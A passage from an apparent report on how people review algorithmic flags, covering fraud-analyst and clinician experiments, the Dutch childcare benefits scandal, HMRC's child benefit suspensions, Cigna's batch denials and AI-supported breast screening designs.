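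But half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally review. The published rates imply that the analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments, which would be reasonable in their usual queue but was bound to cause many mistakes here. They also couldn't pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, and the experiment counted a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one.

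*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the real fraud rate, the option to escalate a payment and 500 payments in each condition. It also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp.

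| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Seconds per payment, second experiment | Possible revenue lost, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Details, score and fake explanation | Not tested | 81–83% | 56–62 | 9.0–9.7% |

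This time the score improved accuracy and saved almost half a minute per payment. Real explanations again slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. Their decisions were about as good with fake explanations as with real ones, although they could tell that the fake ones were poor and rated the information lower.

The last column of the table is a better measure than accuracy because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a fraud that got through as a loss of three times the payment, and a refused genuine customer as a loss of 0.8 times the payment, because that customer might pay another way or come back later. With these costs, an analyst should refuse a payment if the chance of fraud is above 21% (0.8 ÷ 3.8).

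An analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the experiment. But if fraudulent and genuine payments were of similar size, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue. The score raised accuracy mainly because analysts refused fewer genuine customers. They caught about the same share of frauds as before, so the money lost hardly changed.

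Explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with only the payment details, 24% with the score, and 27–36% with real explanations, so a company that judged the explanations by asking analysts whether they liked them would probably have kept them.

With only three analysts, neither experiment provides much evidence about fraud teams in general. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the changes may come from practice. But the comparison shows that an unrealistic mix of cases can easily mislead researchers.

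Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a different flaw in an earlier experiment with five anaesthetists. A system that predicted low blood oxygen and explained its predictions improved the doctors' decisions, but no group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may have caused the improvement.

### Explanations for clinicians and borrowers

Medical studies have found mixed results. The review by Jackson and colleagues includes 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance when a system's advice came with an explanation. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. An explanation can persuade a doctor to accept good advice or help them see what is wrong with bad advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

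Most of these experiments used image classifiers or simulated AI, and only three of the 45 studies in the review used language models. A language model can write a plausible case for either answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from these models made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

The largest experiment on explanations tested people in the role of borrowers, not professional reviewers. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine they had applied for credit, then to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions. Each person judged five decisions, three of which were wrong.

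One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, alongside the average for past applicants. A second saw only the facts the algorithm had used and how important each one was. The third saw a mixture of the two, and the fourth saw that mixture and the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong decision, calculated from the rounded results.

| Error | All data | Facts used | Mixture | Mixture and rule |
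|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm had a false record of a debt | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| It relied on a single fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| It ignored a relevant fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Listing the facts the algorithm had used helped people slightly with the false record, which they could check against the applicant's profile. But it made the other errors harder to spot. In the last case, the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. People who saw all the data could compare that income with the average, but the other explanations left it out because the algorithm hadn't used it.

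Showing people the exact rule harmed their judgements the most. Belton and colleagues suggest that it led people to check whether the algorithm had followed the rule, which it had, instead of asking whether the rule made sense. Another possibility is that people had too much to read. The three groups that learned more about how the algorithm worked made worse judgements overall but felt more confident in their ability to challenge a wrong decision.

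The researchers decided which refusals were wrong using their own simplified model of who would miss a payment, but real lenders also consider other things. Every participant saw an explanation, so the results show only which explanation worked best. Nearly everyone accepted the correct decisions whichever explanation they saw, so the differences between explanations came almost entirely from the wrong decisions.

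These results suggest that an explanation helps when it makes the relevant facts easier to check. A reviewer can compare a recorded debt with a bank statement in seconds, but an analyst given a list of features that raised a fraud score still has to read the payment details to see whether those features matter. Amarasinghe's analysts made a similar point in interviews. They wanted to know whether the highlighted information was accurate and how it related to past decisions, and they suggested using the explanations to bring the relevant details to the front of the screen.

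### Which information has helped, and whom?

| Information | Who benefited | Size of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A model's estimate, compared with none | The public (Green and Chen) | Closed 46% of the gap between people and the model for defendants, and 68% for loans |
| Prediction sets, compared with fixed lists of three | The public (Cresswell and colleagues) | 0.4–0.7 standard deviations in accuracy |
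| A fraud score, compared with none | Three fraud analysts (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | 28 seconds saved per payment and accuracy up 6 points, but no clear saving in money |
| The facts an algorithm used, compared with all available data | Consumers facing a data error (Belton and colleagues) | 2 points more errors caught, but 6–11 points fewer of the other kinds |
| Explanations, compared with advice alone | Clinicians, in 5 of 13 studies (Jackson and colleagues) | Varied, with harm in 2 of the 13 |

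The first and third rows show the value of the system's output, not of information about its limits. Of the other rows, prediction sets show the clearest benefit, but that experiment included no professional reviewers. For professionals, the case for disclosing error rates still rests largely on arithmetic. A reviewer who doesn't know that only one flag in seven is right has no sound starting point for judging a flag.

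## What has happened when alerts were treated as verdicts?

In the first two cases below, wrong flags cost people their income. In the third, they may have left patients with bills that their insurer should have paid. Each organisation had a person between the system and the decision. Only the Dutch case involved a machine-learning model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for the poorest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake on the form turns into a debt. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), after the government began to pursue benefit fraud more harshly in 2011, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded tens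 of thousands of euros from them. Some families lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An algorithm played a part in the scandal and is often blamed for it. From April 2013 to November 2019 the authority ran a "risk classification model" every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, explains how it worked for childcare. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on a few dozen features, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, in principle including all those above 0.8.

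A high score meant that an application looked like earlier ones that contained errors. An honest parent who had misread the form could score as high as a fraudster. The employee who opened the file couldn't see which features had raised the score, so they had nothing specific to check.

One of the features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator confirmed that the authority used this feature from March 2016 to October 2018, though the authority said it had done so since 2013. The regulator judged this use discriminatory. The authority dropped the feature when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

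*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a Dutch government study, tried to establish how selection by the model affected people. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. That percentage counts decisions by staff who were applying very strict rules, which made the model's precision look high, as with Britain's Universal Credit advances. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or late payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim the whole benefit.

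The government study also sampled 100 childcare cases in which staff had stopped the benefit. Staff had written to 92 of the parents for evidence. In 88 of those cases they received no reply or an incomplete one, and they sent a reminder in only six. Some teams stopped the benefit when they sent the reminder, although the law required them to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed. Many of these parents probably lost the benefit because of an unanswered letter, not because anyone had found a false statement.

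To see whether the model made things worse, the study compared 600 childcare cases the model had selected with 600 the authority had picked for a simpler reason, mainly that the benefit was large. Each set included 100 files chosen because the parents were recognised victims of the scandal. Among the other 500 in each set, 146 parents selected by the model and 145 selected by the simpler method were later recognised as victims. Staff had sent reminders more often in the model's cases, but the study found no sign that they had treated those parents more harshly.

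This was the government's own study, and it didn't assess whether any decision was right. The sample contained equal numbers of files for each outcome, so its percentages don't describe applications in general. The comparison failed for rent benefit because staff had asked the other group for almost nothing. But the childcare result is consistent with the compensation figures. Of more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 were later recognised as victims. By June 2021 the government had compensated 19,000 parents, so at least 70% of these parents must have come under suspicion in some other way.

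Amnesty International describes a case of manual selection in which, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if the alert was right about all 150, more than 97% of the people investigated were not among them.

Harsh rules then made the harm worse. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, it added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether either was true. Parents with that label couldn't repay in instalments. Suppose two parents each have a childcare bill of €6,000 and forget the same signature. The poorer one has received €5,760, has to repay all of it and gets the label. The richer one has received about €2,000, which is below the threshold, and so avoids the label. Staff gave the label in 12% of the childcare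 cases that the model selected, but in only 1% of the rent cases. The government study suggests that the debt threshold may explain the difference.

The sources disagree about whether selection by the model immediately suspended payments. Amnesty International says it did. The government study says this was true only of new applications, and that people who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount until the check was over.

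The authority stopped using the model for good in July 2020, and the government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. The regulator fined the authority in 2021. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urged the authority to plan how to test its other selection tools, and it assessed that plan in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

### Child benefit and airline records

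HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, and some don't report the move. In 2024 HMRC started looking for unreported moves by matching its claimants against airline passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The matching involved no AI. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

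A match meant the records suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks. But airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one. A family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data alone couldn't establish where somebody lived.

HMRC followed that advice in its pilot. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because the claimant still had a job in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It found 61% of them ineligible, and took this as support for suspending payments before asking questions. The other 39%, about 1,400 eligible families, also had their payments interrupted.

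HMRC changed the process before the wider rollout in August 2025. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them, so a workshop of operational staff moved the check to the end of the process. For anyone who had flown to a country in the European Economic Area, the letter grew from six pages to 14 and contained more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, so some parents had to explain an absence from before their child was born. HMRC hadn't planned the longer search and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. No senior official was responsible for approving any of these changes.

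HMRC stresses that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence beyond the match.

By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Individual stories like this don't show how common such errors were, but the figures for Northern Ireland show one systematic fault. Of the 826 Northern Irish claimants, 744 were eligible. People there often fly out of the United Kingdom and return through Ireland by land, so the airline data doesn't record their return.

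That count comes from a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee by HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). By 27 July HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, finding 14,400 of the claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible. So 61% of the suspensions in those cases were wrong, which means the match had a precision of 39%.

Earlier figures were very different. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had found just under 5% of the claimants non-compliant. HMRC later corrected its numbers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), but even in the corrected series the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of November to 41% at the end of February. Eligible parents answered quickly, whereas HMRC needed months to close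 the cases of people who never replied. An organisation that judges an alert by its first few hundred closed cases can misjudge the alert's error rate in the same way.

The final figures aren't exact either. HMRC stopped paying people who didn't respond and counted them as ineligible, although some may have missed the letter or given up on answering it. But once complaints mounted, it let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without any documents, so some who had moved abroad may have kept the benefit.

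HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check in late October and automatically restored 5,327 payments. If it had run that check first, about 51% of the remaining matches would have been correct, and around 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments for a time. Dropping the check therefore explains only part of the harm. The larger problem was that HMRC stopped payments before hearing from the families.

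HMRC apologised, backdated the payments it owed and, by April 2026, had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records and given claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. It has also added ferry and rail data and excluded Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland. By late July, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the first 650 cases it closed. That share may change as it closes the slower cases.

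### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna checks bills from doctors and hospitals with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares the treatment on the bill with the diagnosis. A mismatch means Cigna doesn't normally accept that treatment for that diagnosis. Whether this particular patient needed the treatment is a medical question, and the answer may be in the patient's file.

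ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors were rejecting such claims without opening the file. It had worked with The Capitol Forum to obtain internal records covering two months of 2022. Over those two months, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 in one month. Spending a minute on each would have taken her 1,000 hours, or around six months of full-time work.

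Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's account of approving denials in batches, which took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The average therefore doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for a second. The doctor's signature was supposed to be a check on the software, but a doctor who hasn't opened the file can only repeat what the software found.

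Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency issued findings of fraud that no employee had decided. Cigna had a doctor sign every denial, but the doctor could probably add little in 1.2 seconds. The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation for organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. These organisations would have to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

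Nobody has published the number of PxDx denials that were wrong. Many may have been correct under the terms of the patient's plan. Appeals can't establish the error rate, because patients rarely make them. PBS's Ali Rogin reported that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that American health insurers issued in 2021.

Customers in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for older people, appealed much more often. They contested about one in five refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and Cigna reversed about 80% of those, according to figures that a congressional committee chair put to the company and ProPublica also reported. At least 16% of all such refusals were therefore overturned. The share that should have been overturned could be much higher, but the 80% rate can't be applied to every refusal, because people with strong cases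 are probably more likely to appeal. Advance approval is also a different process from PxDx.

In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs object that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". That objection would be just as serious if the software were a simple lookup table.

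In March 2025 the judge dismissed the six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition.

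InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six plaintiffs failed at an earlier stage. The judge accepted Cigna's argument, supported by a statement from one of its medical staff, that they had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients generally can't see which process produced a denial, so they depend on the insurer's records to find out.

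A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. According to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the two sides were still gathering evidence, some of it jointly with a similar case in Connecticut. Three years after the first complaint, the court had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

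### How a flag becomes a verdict

The three organisations had very different tools, but the flags went through some of the same steps.

| Case | What the flag showed | What the organisation did | What could have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | The application resembled earlier incorrect ones | Asked for proof and often stopped the benefit if none came | A reminder or phone call, and a chance to correct small errors |
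| British child benefit | Airline records suggested a long absence | Stopped the benefit, then asked for proof | Payroll records and the family's reply |
| Cigna | Treatment and diagnosis didn't match | Denied payment in batches | The patient's file |

**Agencies didn't apply caveats they knew about.** HMRC knew that the travel data weren't proof of residence, but it relied on a payroll check to act on that knowledge, and the people who moved the check were solving a staffing problem. Similarly, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, quoted in the government study, found that the authority had built its model to find applications with a high risk of error but in use confused that risk with the risk of fraud. A caveat in a design document doesn't protect anyone if the employee handling the case never sees it or has no time to act on it.

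**HMRC suspended payments before the review.** If wrongly suspending a payment is as bad as wrongly making one, the cost rule sets the threshold for suspension at 50%, but HMRC's matches reached only 39%.

A month's notice before payments stopped would also have cost HMRC little, and the 14,400 eligible families could have answered the letter while they were still being paid. Child benefit is worth about £117 a month for a family with one child and £195 for a family with two, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for that month would have cost between £1 million and £2 million, even if HMRC had never recovered any of it. HMRC puts its savings from the exercise at £60 million.

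**The person flagged had to disprove the flag.** HMRC asked parents for evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the school and a summary from their doctor. Amnesty International reports that Dutch parents who asked what was missing from their files often got no answer. But in the government study's sample, 441 of the 448 first letters clearly stated what the authority wanted. Both accounts may be right, because Amnesty International drew on investigations of the whole scandal, while the sample covered only one kind of check.

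Once the burden of proof has moved to parents, failure to send a complete reply counts as evidence against them, and the strength of that evidence depends on the letter. Suppose 90% of parents who have moved abroad fail to send a complete reply, as do 20% of eligible parents. Failure to reply in full then multiplies the odds of ineligibility by 4.5. If a longer form raises the figure for eligible parents to 45% and leaves the other unchanged, the odds only double. The organisation then has weaker evidence against each parent who fails to reply in full, but it ends more claims and counts them as successes, so the longer form would appear to work better in its statistics.

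**Old flags led to new reviews.** After a check, Dutch staff could mark a parent for separate treatment, which sent every later application or change from that parent to manual review. Their instructions didn't say clearly when the marker was justified. Staff used it in 233 of the 600 childcare files that the model had selected and in 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. They asked for new evidence in only seven of the 233 selected files. But a reviewer who finds an old marker in a file may count the same suspicion twice.

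The authority also used the model's scores in joint work with other bodies, although the accounting firm PwC found that this hadn't directly led to any cut in benefits. The model may have repeated old mistakes because, like the Universal Credit model, it learned from past judgements. The Dutch benefits agency has since deleted all separate-treatment markers more than a year old and tightened the rules for adding new ones.

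## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

HMRC, the Dutch tax authority and Cigna all put a person between the system and the decision, but organised the work so that the reviewer had little chance of catching a wrong flag. Other arrangements give reviewers a better chance, and differ mainly in when the reviewer sees the system's output. Timing matters because a reviewer who hasn't seen the output can still judge the case independently.

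Independence matters because two checks catch more errors than one check only if they miss different cases. Suppose a benefits system misses 20 of 100 frauds, and a reviewer who read every claim would also miss 20. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer misses a fifth of the 20 frauds the system missed, so four get past both. If the reviewer passes every claim the system didn't flag, all 20 get past both.

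In practice, some frauds are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose 20 of the 100 are hard and 80 are easy, and the system and the reviewer each miss 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Each still misses 20, but about eight now get past both. Hiding the system's output from the reviewer can't prevent this overlap, because the same frauds are hard for both.

Two independent checks also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims and either can trigger an investigation, nearly 10% of genuine claimants could face one, so somebody has to decide what happens when the checks disagree.

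| Arrangement | What the reviewer knows when first judging the case | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown from the start | The case and the output | Mostly lost |
| Reviewer decides first | The case | Kept for the first judgement, which the reviewer can then change |
| AI as second reader | The case | Kept, with an alert afterwards if the AI disagrees |
| AI sorts cases between one reader and two | The case, and often its risk score | Partly lost, and most cases get only one human judgement |
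| Output hidden throughout | The case | Kept, but the reviewer can't learn anything from the output |

### Deciding before seeing the output

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 American online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what could replace it. A simulated AI suggested answers, but named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

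The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. It combines the three delaying methods because they worked about equally well. The middle row is an approximation calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

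Delaying the AI's suggestion more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse in those cases than people who had no AI. Delay didn't improve results overall, apparently because people also made less use of good suggestions. If the effects stayed the same with a different AI, delay would improve overall results only if that AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. That figure is rough because the five-point loss on good suggestions could be partly chance, and it would be lower if following bad advice did more harm than ignoring good advice.

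Participants rated the delayed designs as more complex, but did not clearly trust them less or feel less willing to use them. Managers have reason to be wary of these ratings, though, because the people who trusted the AI most and liked the system best did worse when the AI was wrong.

Professionals seem to face the same trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, and the rest recorded their own findings before seeing it. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI's output differed from their findings, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They also rated the AI as less useful. Deciding first didn't take them any longer.

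The AI was more accurate than these radiologists, so their reluctance to revise their readings made them slightly less accurate. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start did only slightly better because they also adopted its mistakes. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, whether radiologists saw the output before or after making their own reading made little difference to how far they followed it.

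With language models, doctors haven't so far done better by answering before they see the AI's assessment. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who read the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The three-point gap could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the doctors who saw the AI first did about nine points better. They also spent about a minute less on each case, or a minute and a half less when doctors who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded.

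The AI scored 87% alone, so the doctors had few of its errors to catch. A trial with more wrong advice might well have favoured the doctors who decided first.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's analysis was less independent when doctors answered first. These doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model was instructed to ignore them and analyse the case separately. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice. An organisation can avoid this by running the model on the case file before the reviewer's answer is entered.

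*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors who used an AI throughout did about as well as those who consulted it only after making their own diagnosis, and sometimes better. Only a few doctors worked each way, so differences in their ability could explain the result. The doctors who judged first each corrected 35–47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's output.

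Deciding before seeing the AI's advice therefore protects reviewers well when the advice is wrong, but they gain little from it when it is right. This approach suits systems that are often wrong or whose mistakes do serious harm.

### Alerts that appear only on disagreement

A second-reader system interrupts the reviewer only when it has found something the reviewer hasn't. Breast screening provides the best evidence from real work. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and they call a woman back for more tests if they suspect cancer.

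*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Radiologists could choose to read a mammogram in software with AI support. The AI classified about 1.5% of mammograms as highly suspicious, but the software did not show this to the radiologist at first. If the radiologist judged one of these mammograms normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

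The alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with roughly one for every 160 women screened. According to the study, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist reading the mammogram might have caught some. The study doesn't show how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

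This design prevents one kind of automation bias. The AI's marks appear only after the radiologist has finished searching, so the radiologist can't skip the search because the AI has marked nothing, as readers in the English eye-tracking experiment seemed to do. But radiologists who know that an alert will flag what they miss may gradually search less carefully, and PRAIM didn't test for that.

At the other end of the scale, the software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist before anyone had read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on mammograms without a label. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, which in this case could spare healthy women unnecessary tests. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group.

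Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while the share called back stayed about the same. These estimates depend heavily on an adjustment for differences between the two groups, which arose because some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and radiologists called back 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The researchers checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar answers, but some of them work for Vara, which makes the software, and random assignment would have made the adjustment unnecessary.

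In an emergency medicine study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 Turkish doctors to look at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The doctors gave an opinion on each X-ray, then saw it again with the AI's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan, which is more reliable. The study reports that the share of hard-to-see cases caught rose from 55% to 85%.

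About half of that rise comes from how the researchers counted CT scans. They counted a doctor who was unsure and wanted a scan before the AI's marks appeared as having missed the collapsed lung, but a doctor who ordered one afterwards as having caught it. If a scan counted as a catch both times, the share caught would rise from 71% to 85%, which is still a worthwhile gain.

The AI was also right about all 20 X-rays, because the researchers had left out any that it got wrong, so the experiment can't show how many wrong alerts the doctors would have followed. Even so, scan orders for patients with healthy lungs rose from 7% to 13%. And 30% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other, probably because the options were confusing.

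### Hiding the output

An organisation can go further and never show reviewers the AI's output, as DWP does with the score behind its referrals. Somebody else then has to combine the reviewer's judgement with the AI's. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and every mammogram above a set score went to a joint meeting of radiologists, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

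According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists, and called back 4% fewer women. The gain in cancers found could be anywhere from zero to 9%. But the comparison suggests that the AI's output can still be useful when reviewers don't see it, provided that disagreements go to people with time to discuss them. Without that step, a reviewer who never sees the output can't correct a mistake it would have revealed.

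### One reader or two

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The trial randomly assigned women in southwest Sweden to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the second group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

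Radiologists in the AI group could see the score from the start, so their first judgement wasn't independent of it. For about the riskiest 30% of mammograms, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists saw these marks only after reading the mammogram without them. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, which is normal in that region.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. These are the closest thing screening has to a count of missed cases. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*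 gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. They called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were hardly any extra false alarms.

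The difference in interval cancers is less certain. The trial was designed to check that AI support didn't raise their rate by more than 20%, and the result met that criterion. The estimated change is a 12% fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

Sensitivity improved mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, and only slightly because 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the remaining 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the sensitivity figure even though the women underwent unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

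MASAI also tested several changes together, so it can't show which of them helped. The radiologists had the AI's scores and marks, and were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong. That instruction alone could account for some of the extra cancers found.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently when used as a supervised second reader or to sort cases. But 18 of the studies used past records, and only one was a randomised trial.

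### Would this work for benefits or payments?

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. A benefits office or bank that copied the arrangement couldn't count on similar results.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. In fraud detection, usually nobody reviews the cases the system doesn't flag. Using AI to go from two readers to one is much safer than using it to go from one to none. MASAI didn't test going from one to none, so it isn't evidence that a bank can safely leave low-scoring payments unreviewed.

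Screening programmes also find out about most of their errors. A biopsy settles most suspicions within weeks, and cancer registries reveal most missed cases within a couple of years. If AI support had made Swedish radiologists careless, a rise in interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) would eventually have shown it. Missed benefit fraud usually stays hidden, so staff in a benefits office could become just as careless and notice only that the queue was shorter.

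A woman who is called back has more tests, and treatment starts only after doctors have confirmed a cancer, but HMRC's suspensions took effect before anyone had confirmed anything. Fraud detection also differs from cancer screening because fraudsters can learn which features produce a low score.

Even another screening programme might get different results after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 94%. Because MASAI gave a second reader only to women with the top score, the update would change which women got one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, so most of these would still have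 had only one reader.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

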